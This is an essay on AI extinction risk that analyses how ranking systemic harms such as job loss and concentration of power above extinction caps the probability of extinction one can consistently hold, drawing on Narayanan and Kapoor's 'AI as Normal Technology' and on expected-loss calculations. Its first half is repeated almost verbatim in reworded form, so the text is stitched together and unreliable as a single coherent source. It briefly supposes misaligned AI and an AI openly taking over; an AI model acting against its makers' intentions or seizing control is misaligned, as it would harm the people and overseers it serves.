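# Skeptics' stated probabilities of AI extinction and the limits their priorities imply

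## What does it mean to rank AI extinction below other AI harms?

Researchers disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) governments and funders should deal with first. Some would start with the possibility that AI kills everyone. Others prioritize the systemic harms that ordinary use of AI does to society, such as job loss, inequality, surveillance, concentration of power, and democratic decline. These harms are large but fall short of mass death, and people who put them first usually add that extinction is unlikely.

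A person can think AI extinction unlikely and still give it a probability too high for the low priority they assign it. Suppose someone puts the chance at 1% this century. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so if this person weighs harms by size and likelihood, a 1% chance of losing everybody counts for as much as the certain loss of 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany. It is then hard to see how job losses could matter more. They may have a good answer, perhaps that they don't weigh harms this way at all, but they need a reason beyond extinction being unlikely.

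### Credence and expected loss

The 1% in that example is a credence, the probability a person assigns to an event to express how strongly they expect it. A credence need not come from counting past cases, and there are no past human extinctions to count. Most people never put numbers on their credences. A stated credence is one that somebody has given as a number in a survey, tournament, article or interview. People debating AI often call this number "p(doom)".

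Multiplying a credence by the size of the harm gives the expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability} \times \text{size of the harm}$$

A harm that is certain to kill a million people has the same expected loss as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm that would kill a billion. A lot of the difficulty is in measuring the size of each harm. Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive. Some people also count everyone who would otherwise have been born later, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh everything else. Systemic harms are mostly measured in units other than deaths, such as lost wages or lost freedoms, so comparing them with extinction requires converting them to a common unit. Once a person has decided whom to count and how to convert the harms, ranking extinction below systemic harms limits how high a probability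 of extinction they can consistently assign.

Extinction is the death of all humans, though some studies also count a world with a few thousand survivors. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilization in which many people survive. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humans within five years. That would kill more than 800 million people, but humanity could recover. Since extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, its probability can't be higher than that of existential catastrophe. Using an estimate for one of these events as an estimate for another can easily make it wrong by a large factor.

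### The ranking in "AI as Normal Technology"

The clearest published ranking comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They argue that it may transform the economy, but over decades, as firms and institutions reorganize around it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They therefore reject the label of AI skeptic. They are skeptical only about the prospect of an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

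Narayanan and Kapoor's chapter on risk first covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), all of which could in principle turn catastrophic or existential. It then turns to systemic harms, including entrenched bias and discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance, and help for authoritarian governments. If AI is normal technology, they write, the systemic risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones".

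The comparison ranks systemic harms above the whole class of catastrophic risks, including a terrorist attack or an accident that would leave most of humanity alive. If systemic harms outweigh all these risks taken together, they also outweigh extinction, which is one of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank extinction below systemic harms because systemic harms don't need an exotic cause. They arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Industrial Revolution, which crowded workers into cities under harsh conditions and provoked socialism and Marxism in response. This is a decent argument that systemic harms are likely, but it doesn't show that they are worse than a small chance of everyone dying, because it doesn't address how small that chance is. The case that the chance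 is small enough has to rest on the premise that AI is normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank non-existential harms above an existential one. They think the systemic harms on their list are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They say their shift of focus roughly follows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" existential risk, where an AI openly takes over, and "accumulative" existential risk, where many smaller AI-induced threats gradually wear down political and economic structures. Skeptics could avoid such a ranking by arguing that systemic harms can themselves end in existential catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

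The ranking matters in practice because some remedies for one kind of harm worsen the other. Nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market and give more control to governments and a few firms. Releasing models openly spreads power more widely but makes a dangerous system harder to contain. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarized the advice as "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". Transparency rules and research on risks involve less of a trade-off, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

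### What the ranking is conditional on

The words "If AI is normal technology" are easy to read past. They make the ranking conditional, and a conditional ranking is compatible with almost any overall probability of extinction. The overall figure combines two cases:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{normal}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{normal}) + P(\text{not normal}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{not normal})$$

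In an invented example, a reader is 90% sure that AI is normal technology, and she puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall probability of extinction is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that AI isn't normal technology. She can agree with the essay's conditional claim and still have reason to rank extinction high. To rank it below other harms in the actual world on the basis of that claim, she would need to be much surer that AI is normal technology, or much less worried about what happens if it isn't.

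Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe what they see as the median outcome and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median has half the probability on each side of it, but it doesn't determine how bad the worst outcomes are. Two people could agree on the median future for AI while one puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other at one in twenty.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It defines a risk as speculative when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could find out, so the word doesn't imply a low probability. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which was a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements resolved the question.

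Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no probability of AI extinction because they think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They made that case in a July 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But they concede there that the number would matter if anyone could justify it. They write that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society, and that even a 1% risk would have drastic policy implications because billions of lives are at stake. They mean this as a warning against acting on unfounded figures, but it also shows that they, like their opponents, see that a low probability of extinction doesn't by itself justify a low priority.

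### Later writing by the same authors

In several later pieces, Narayanan and Kapoor keep the ranking but say more about what would overturn it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they restated their thesis and conceded that they should have been clearer that resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, has a role against diffuse social risks as well as catastrophic ones. They also acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively. If it is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong. This makes the ranking harder to rely on, because the "not normal" case would look very different from the normal one.

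Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI races to superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agree that if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply) within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen, but they accept that if it did, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides also agree that nobody has solved how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

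The May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but rejected their account of risk. It separates two arguments that readers had treated as one. They expect AI to change the labor market slowly because organizations adopt it slowly. Attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything, so the misuse claim depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. I think this distinction matters more for the ranking than it may seem to.

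## What does it mean to rank AI extinction below other AI harms?

Researchers disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) governments and funders should address first. Some prioritize the risk that AI kills everyone. Others prioritize the systemic harms of ordinary AI use, such as job loss, inequality, surveillance, concentration of power, and democratic decline. These harms are large but fall short of mass death, and people who put them first usually add that extinction is unlikely.

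Calling AI extinction unlikely doesn't settle whether it ranks below other AI harms. Suppose someone gives it a 1% chance this century, so they are almost sure it won't happen. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 1% of that is 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. If this person weighs harms by size and likelihood, a 1% chance of losing everybody counts for as much as the certain loss of 82 million people, and it becomes hard to see how job losses could matter more. They may have a good answer (perhaps they don't weigh harms this way at all), but they can't justify the ranking just by saying extinction is unlikely, because even a low probability can be too high for the priority they assign it.

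### Credence and expected loss

The 1% in that example is a credence, a probability that measures how strongly a person expects an event. People can have credences about events with no past cases to count, such as human extinction. Most people never put numbers on their credences. A stated credence is one that somebody has given as a number, in a survey, a tournament, an article or an interview. In debates about AI, this number is often called "p(doom)".

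Multiplying a credence by the size of the harm gives the expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability} \times \text{size of the harm}$$

A harm that will certainly kill a million people has the same expected loss as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm that would kill a billion. Much of the difficulty in comparing harms this way is in measuring their size. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, counting only those now alive. Some people also count everyone who would otherwise have been born later, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh every other harm. Systemic harms are mostly measured in units other than deaths, such as lost wages or lost freedoms, so someone has to convert them before comparing them with extinction. Once a person has decided whom to count and how to convert these losses, ranking extinction below systemic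 harms limits how high a probability of extinction they can consistently hold.

The event also needs a definition. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some studies also count outcomes with a few thousand survivors. Existential catastrophe also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilization that leaves many people alive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, also asked about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of humans within five years. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, even though it would kill more than 800 million people. Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's probability for extinction must be no higher than their probability for existential catastrophe. Using a probability for one of these events as if it were for another can badly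 distort the comparison.

### The ranking in "AI as Normal Technology"

The clearest published ranking comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may transform the economy, but over decades, as firms and institutions slowly reorganize around it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't consider themselves AI skeptics, but they doubt the prospect of an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

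Narayanan and Kapoor first discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), all of which could in principle become catastrophic or existential. They then list systemic harms: entrenched bias and discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance, and help for authoritarian governments. If AI is normal technology, they write, these systemic risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones".

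These skeptics rank systemic harms above the whole class of catastrophic risks, which includes extinction as well as terrorist attacks and accidents that would leave most of humanity alive. If systemic harms outweigh all of these risks combined, they also outweigh extinction alone.

Their reason is that systemic harms don't require anything exotic to happen first. These harms arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. They point to the Industrial Revolution, which crowded workers into cities under harsh conditions and helped give rise to socialism and Marxism. This is a decent argument that systemic harms are likely, but it doesn't establish that they are worse than a small chance of everyone dying, because it leaves open how small that chance is. For that, they have to rely on the premise that AI is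 normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harms above an existential one, even though they think the systemic harms on their list, while extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential. They say their shift of focus roughly follows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" existential risk, where an AI openly takes over, and "accumulative" existential risk, where many smaller threats gradually wear down political and economic structures. But they don't use the accumulative view to justify their ranking by arguing that systemic harms can themselves end in existential catastrophe.

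The order matters because some remedies for one kind of harm aggravate the other. Nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market and give governments and a few firms more control. Open release of models spreads power more widely but makes a dangerous system harder to contain. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarized the advice as "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". Transparency rules and research on risks involve less of a trade-off, and the two authors support them whichever view of AI turns out right.

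### What the ranking is conditional on

The words "If AI is normal technology" are easy to read past. They make the ranking conditional, and a conditional ranking is compatible with a wide range of overall probabilities of extinction. The overall figure combines two cases:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{normal}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{normal}) + P(\text{not normal}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{not normal})$$

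Suppose a hypothetical reader is 90% sure that AI is normal technology. She puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall probability of extinction is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that AI isn't normal technology. She can accept the essay's conditional claim and still have reason to rank extinction high. To rank it low unconditionally, she would need to be much surer that AI is normal technology or think extinction much less likely if it isn't.

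Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median has half the probability on each side of it, so it doesn't determine how likely the worst outcomes are. Two people could agree on the median future for AI while one puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other at one in twenty.

They do call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but "speculative" in their sense doesn't imply a low probability. It means that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers could put a number on that risk while it was still speculative, before later measurements resolved the question.

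Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no number because they think probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They argued this in their newsletter in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but granted that the size of the number would matter if anyone could justify it. They wrote that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society, and that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would have drastic policy implications. They meant this as a warning against acting on unfounded figures, but the puzzle about low probabilities and low priorities also arises from their own reasoning.

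### Later writing by the same authors

Narayanan and Kapoor have returned to the subject several times, keeping the ranking but saying more about what would overturn it. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated the thesis and conceded that they should have been clearer that resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, has a role against diffuse social risks as well as catastrophic ones. They also acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively. If it is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the ranking, because the ranking depends on the thesis and gives no guidance if the thesis fails entirely.

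Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI developers reaching superintelligence within a few years. In the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, both sides agree that if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply) within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen, but they accept that if it did, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

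*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted the argument that AI will change the economy slowly but rejected the accompanying account of risk. The claim that the labor market will change slowly rests on slow adoption. The claim about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. The argument for slow change in offices therefore doesn't give readers a reason to think catastrophic misuse improbable, and ranking extinction below other AI harms requires support for both claims.

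Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, retains the condition that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, breaks the pattern. It also contains the closest thing to a new statement of the ranking. Some people worry that AI systems will own and run companies and that a misaligned one would do something terrible. Narayanan replied that such a future would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI was aligned.

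### Other people who put extinction lower

People other than the essay's two authors also hold this position, although some got it from them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a discussion of the essay by practitioners at the Austin ML Journal Club, welcomes it for confirming their sense that "the most pressing issues aren't about preventing AGI apocalypse". The practitioners would rather work on careful deployment, institutional safeguards and the gap between benchmark scores and working products.

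The economist Kaushik Basu also turns from extinction fears to a systemic harm. The headline of his *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* continues, "Not if we curb Big Tech's concentrations of wealth". Here Basu puts concentrated wealth first at least partly because it could lead to the apocalypse, and someone who reasons this way has much less need to choose between the two concerns.

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, compared AI with a virus when Broad and Metz (2026) asked him about the danger for *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Between an AI escaping a laboratory and killing millions and a virus doing the same, he said, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." He ranked the two firmly but gave no probability. His comparison concerns millions of deaths, well short of extinction, and doesn't cover AI's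 effects on jobs or democracy.

### Low numbers and low rankings

A skeptic about extinction is someone who thinks it unlikely this century. Some skeptics, including many of the forecasters in the XPT, have put a low probability on record. A forecast records only how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, and someone who writes down half a percent may still regard that as a reason to drop everything else.

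Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor in their essay and Etzioni in his interview, rank the risk low without stating a probability. We can work out from a ranking how low the person's credence would have to be, but here we have no stated credence to compare it with. Some writers object to the number itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is skeptical of the whole p(doom) discourse, but takes seriously the harm that governments and criminals could do with AI tools.

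Other people have both stated a low probability of AI extinction and ranked the risk low. Only they can contradict themselves in the way the puzzle describes. Comparing a forecaster's 0.5% with an essayist's list of priorities can't show that either person is inconsistent, because neither endorsed the other's view. The comparison can still help show whether someone who believed the forecaster could consistently adopt the essayist's ranking.

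## How does a ranking put a cap on the probability of extinction?

A ranking's implied cap is the highest probability of extinction that someone can assign while keeping the ranking and comparing harms by expected loss. Deriving the cap takes one line of algebra. Most of the disagreement is about the inputs, and defensible inputs give caps that differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

### The derivation

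Let $S$ be a systemic harm that has probability $q$ and causes a loss $L_S$ if it happens. Let $X$ be extinction, with probability $p$ and loss $L_X$. Ranking $S$ above $X$ by expected loss means that

$$q \, L_S > p \, L_X$$

Dividing both sides by $L_X$ gives

$$p < \frac{q \, L_S}{L_X}$$

The right-hand side is the cap. The two losses can be measured in any shared unit, because the unit cancels. If both harms fall on the same people, the number of people cancels too, leaving a comparison of how much an average person would lose from each harm.

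The cap is proportional to $q$, so a systemic harm that is 50% likely gives a cap half as high as one that is certain. Several systemic harms together give a higher cap than any one of them, because their expected losses add up.

The cap applies only to people who accept weighing harms by their probability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI policy. They distrust the probabilities and also think the losses are too uncertain to use, since nobody can reliably say how much harm a restrictive policy would do or even whether it would reduce the risk. In their view, the size of the loss from extinction also depends on a person's moral values. For people who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, the cap shows only what they would have to believe if they did weigh harms this way.

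### An illustrative example

Nobody has measured the total systemic harm of AI, so this example uses an invented figure. Suppose AI is certain to reduce the well-being of each of the 8.2 billion people now alive by 1% for ten years. A life-year is one year of life at a person's normal level of well-being, so each person loses 0.1 life-years and the world loses 820 million. This is a large harm, equal to the total if one person in ten lost 10% of their well-being for a decade and everyone else was unaffected.

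Immediate extinction would cost each person the rest of their life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts this at about 40 years on average. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounds. The cap is then

$$p < \frac{1 \times 0.1}{40} = 0.0025 = 0.25\%$$

or one in 400. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can rank this harm above extinction. At 0.5% they can't, unless they change one of the inputs.

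A rough estimate of 40 years is enough here. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, used older population figures and got 32.5 years, which would raise the cap to 0.31%. Both estimates are probably a bit low, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth. Correcting for that would lower the cap slightly.

The duration of the systemic harm matters much more. If people lose 1% of their well-being for the rest of their lives, each loses 0.4 life-years, and the cap rises to 1%. Both losses now last 40 years, so the duration cancels out and the cap on immediate extinction equals the share of well-being lost. A person who thinks AI will make everyone 5% worse off for life could put the chance of extinction as high as 5% and keep the ranking.

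Measuring the harms in money gives a different cap. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses US consumption of about $56,000 per person per year and a value of $10 million per life, which US agencies typically use for safety rules. Losing 1% of consumption for ten years costs $5,600, and dividing that by $10 million gives a cap of 0.056%. This is much lower than 0.25% because Americans, on these figures, value a year of life at several times what they consume in it. A skeptic worried about lost income therefore gets a lower cap than one worried about lost well-being, even if both describe the harm as "1%".

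The cap also depends on how bad death is, which is disputed. Lewis mentions that people who reject the view that death is bad because of the life it takes away may discount the loss, which would raise the cap. Extinction might also involve harms beyond the lost years of life, which would lower it.

All these caps are for a bare ranking, in which the systemic harm need only be slightly more important. If Narayanan and Kapoor's "far more important" means at least ten times as important, the cap in the ten-year example falls from 0.25% to 0.025%. Their ranking also covers the whole class of catastrophic risks, so the limit applies to the combined expected loss from extinction and everything else in that class. For example, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has an expected loss of $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 40 = 0.04$ life-years per person. Under a bare ranking, subtracting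 this from the 0.1 life-years on the other side of the comparison leaves 0.06, which caps the probability of extinction at 0.15%.

### If extinction comes later

People now alive would lose far fewer years of life to extinction in fifty years than to extinction tomorrow, because many of them would have died by then anyway. Suppose they would lose 15 years each on average. The cap is then $0.1/15$, or about 0.67%, for the ten-year harm and about 2.7% for the lifelong harm.

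Fifteen years is a reasonable figure for the average loss of life if extinction comes at an unknown date this century. As a rough check, if people's remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years (the same average of 40) and extinction is equally likely in every year until 2100, the average loss is about 14 years. Lewis also spreads the risk evenly over the century, but suspects that the true risk is lower now and higher later. A later risk would reduce the loss to people now alive and raise the cap further.

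If we strictly count only people now alive, extinction in 2100 would shorten their lives by an average of about 0.2 years, under the same assumption about lifetimes. Nearly all of that loss would fall on people who are small children today. The cap for the ten-year harm would be about 44%. The strange result is that somebody could think it almost as likely as not that humanity will die out in 2100 and still be more worried about a decade of slightly lower well-being.

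Few people would accept this. Lewis describes a less extreme view, which also counts people who will exist whatever we do. On that view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it kills, even though none of them has been born. The United Nations (2024) expects a world population of about 10.2 billion at the end of the century. If extinction then took 40 years of life from each of them, the cap for the ten-year harm would fall back to about 0.2%. An older population would have fewer years left to lose, so the true cap would be somewhat higher. Delay therefore raises the cap a lot only for someone who thinks the deaths of future people matter less than those of people now alive.

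### People who would never be born

Extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing. Suppose humanity would otherwise have lasted another ten centuries, with 10 billion births in each and 70 years per life. The number of births is modest. The Daily Tribune (2024) reported an expected 4.2 births per second worldwide in January 2025, a rate that would give about 13 billion a century. The lost future lives come to

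$$10 \times 10 \text{ billion} \times 70 = 7 \text{ trillion life-years}$$

Adding the 328 billion life-years that people now alive would lose brings the total to 7.33 trillion. The systemic harm is still 820 million life-years, so the cap is about 0.011%, or one in 9,000.

The ten centuries are an arbitrary choice, and a longer future lowers the cap. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* lists how many lives preventing extinction might be said to save, from 8 billion for people alive today and 80 billion for the next ten generations to 625 quadrillion for everyone who could ever be born, an estimate from Our World in Data. With 625 quadrillion lives of 70 years each, the cap would be about one in 50 billion, which no forecaster can distinguish from zero. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that at this scale even a tiny reduction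 in the probability of catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value.

How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people depends on whether future people count. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, quote the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. If only people now alive count, going from the first outcome to the second is 99 times as bad as going from the second to the third. Parfit counted all generations and thought the last step was much worse. The figures in the example support his view if the surviving 1% would have rebuilt the population. When 99% are killed, people now alive lose about 325 billion life-years. Killing the remaining 1% removes a further 7 trillion, almost all of them in lives that never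 begin.

People who care about systemic harms often also care about future generations, for instance because inequality or a damaged democracy could outlast everyone now alive. They can add those losses to $L_S$, but they must then also add the future generations lost to extinction to $L_X$. Counting future generations in only one of the two would make the cap far too high or far too low.

With the unborn on both sides, the cap depends mainly on how long the systemic harm lasts compared with how long humanity would have lasted. Suppose the 1% loss of well-being affects everyone now alive and everyone born in the next century, and then ends. It costs about 10.3 billion life-years out of 7.33 trillion, for a cap of 0.14%. If it affects every life for all ten centuries, the cap is back at 1%, because the number of future people cancels just as the 40 years did. The general rule for a harm that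 is as permanent as extinction is

$$p < q \times f$$

where $f$ is the share of well-being that the harm takes from every life.

A lasting tyranny is the obvious example of such a harm. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will permanently lock in a worldwide dictatorship, and that life under it would be 20% worse, their ranking caps the probability of extinction at 2%, however many future people they count. The cap would be higher if they thought the dictatorship would be harsher or more likely. This is a strong position for anyone who prioritizes concentrated power over extinction, but it requires believing in permanent systemic harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that systemic harms will be existential, so they would have to change their minds before using this argument.

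Some systemic harms also change how many people are born. The post *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* puts bed nets in the same category as work against extinction, because both matter mainly for their effect on the number of people or life-years. If surveillance or unemployment led to fewer births, someone who counts the unborn would have to include those missing lives in the systemic harms. The example leaves them out because its harm makes lives worse without reducing their number.

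### Ranking by size and ranking the next dollar

The caps so far apply to rankings by size, which compare the expected loss from each problem. But a funder usually needs to know where the next dollar would do the most good. The *Discussion Thread* for an online debate week on existential choices used "on the margin" in this sense, to refer to where the next person or funder with no prior preference should go. A very large problem can be a poor use of the next dollar if money hardly reduces it.

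Tractability is how much of a harm or risk a given amount of money removes. Let $t_S$ be the share of the systemic harm that one more dollar removes, and $t_X$ the share of the extinction risk that it removes. The next dollar should go to the systemic harm if

$$t_S \, q \, L_S > t_X \, p \, L_X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p < \frac{q \, L_S}{L_X} \times \frac{t_S}{t_X}$$

This cap is the earlier one multiplied by the ratio of the two tractabilities. If a dollar removes ten times as large a share of the systemic harm as of the extinction risk, every cap in the example rises tenfold.

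| Illustrative case | Loss from systemic harm (life-years) | Loss from extinction (life-years) | Cap by size | Cap if money removes a ten times larger share of the systemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year harm, immediate extinction | 820 million | 328 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Lifelong harm, immediate extinction | 3.28 billion | 328 billion | 1% | 10% |
| Ten-year harm, later extinction | 820 million | 123 billion | 0.67% | 6.7% |
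| Ten-year harm, immediate extinction, ten further centuries counted | 820 million | 7.33 trillion | 0.011% | 0.11% |

The tenfold advantage is invented, like the rest of the example. It could be right, since governments have long experience with labor law and competition policy, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe. But work on extinction risk could instead have the advantage, because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem tend to achieve more than later ones. Suppose every doubling of spending removes the same share of either problem, and the world already spends a hundred times as much on the systemic harm. One more dollar would then remove a hundred times as large a share of the extinction risk as of the systemic harm, and the 0.25% cap would drop to 0.0025%.

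Lewis's estimate shows how the two kinds of ranking can differ. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes this century, and that spending $1 billion a year would cut it to 0.99%. Counting only people now alive, he estimated an average cost of about $9,200 per life-year saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That is better value than extra healthcare spending in rich countries but worse than the best global health programs. Someone who accepts these figures can consider the expected loss from extinction enormous and still give the next dollar to global health.

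Lewis treats tractability as a separate assumption. If the money reduced the risk by a tenth as much, each life-year would cost about ten times more. The cost also depends on the probability of extinction, so a ranking can cap that probability. If money still removed the same share of the risk, the risk would have to be about 9% instead of 1% for the spending to match a program that saves a life-year for $1,000. A person who says the next dollar should go to such a program could therefore put the probability of extinction as high as about 9% without contradicting themselves.

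Writers on AI risk don't always make clear which ranking they mean. "More important" sounds like a claim about the size of a problem, while advice to shift attention or funding is closer to a claim about how much good additional resources would do. A writer who ranks uses of the next dollar needs evidence about what money can achieve, not just a list of how serious the systemic harms are.

### What a conditional ranking caps

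Because Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking is conditional, it caps only the probability of extinction in a world where AI is normal technology:

$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{normal}) < \frac{q \, L_S}{L_X}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of the systemic harm in that same world. Someone can stay below this cap and still be above the cap for an unconditional ranking.

Take someone who is 90% sure of the normal technology view. They see no risk of extinction at all if it is right, and a 5% risk if it is wrong. Their overall probability is

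$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.5\%$$

They satisfy the conditional ranking, because zero is below every cap. But 0.5% is twice the 0.25% cap for the ten-year harm, so on those assumptions they can't hold the same ranking unconditionally. If they expect the systemic harm only in the normal world, its overall probability is 90%, which lowers the cap for the unconditional ranking to 0.225%.

If the risk of extinction is 5% should the normal technology view be wrong, keeping the overall probability below 0.25% requires at least 95% confidence in that view. The 0.011% cap, which counts ten centuries of future people, requires about 99.8%. Both figures assume that the systemic harm is certain whether or not the view is right, and that there is no extinction risk if it is right. Relaxing either assumption would raise the required confidence.

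### Thresholds for other decisions

Whether a probability is high or low depends on the decision it informs. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments must prioritize and don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. Most people would agree with that priority, presumably because they think such an extinction is far too unlikely to justify spending anything on it. This assumes a threshold probability below which a risk doesn't warrant spending, even if nobody has calculated it.

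A disagreement about the probability of extinction affects the ranking only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the cap. If the cap is 0.25%, two people who put the risk at 2% and 20% differ by a factor of ten, but neither can put the systemic harm first. If they put it at 0.1% and 0.5%, only the person with the lower estimate can. If both also counted ten centuries of future people, neither could, because the cap would fall far below both estimates.

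Jones's paper contains the closest published counterpart to the cap, though it compares reducing the risk with ordinary consumption instead of with another harm. In his model, the amount worth spending depends on the product of how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone about a decade from now, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. By then an average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms. Avoiding the half of the risk that spending can remove is therefore worth

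$$0.5 \times 1\% \times 120 = 0.6$$

or 60% of one year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by 5, his approximate measure of how effective a decade of spending would be, and gets 3. Spending nothing is optimal only if the result is below 1, so at a 1% risk society should spend, and his full solution recommends almost 16% of GDP a year. At a 0.1% risk the result is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The threshold in between is about 0.33%.

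The threshold changes with the other inputs, much as the cap does. Jones notes that if the spending were five times less effective, the result at a 1% risk would fall to 0.6, where spending nothing is best. The threshold would then be about 1.7%. He also adds one future generation the size of the present population, with each life in it worth twice the remaining life of an average person now. This triples the value at stake and would lower the threshold to about 0.11%. Finally, he ran the model ten million times with uncertain inputs, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and counting only people now alive. Spending nothing was best in about a third of the runs.

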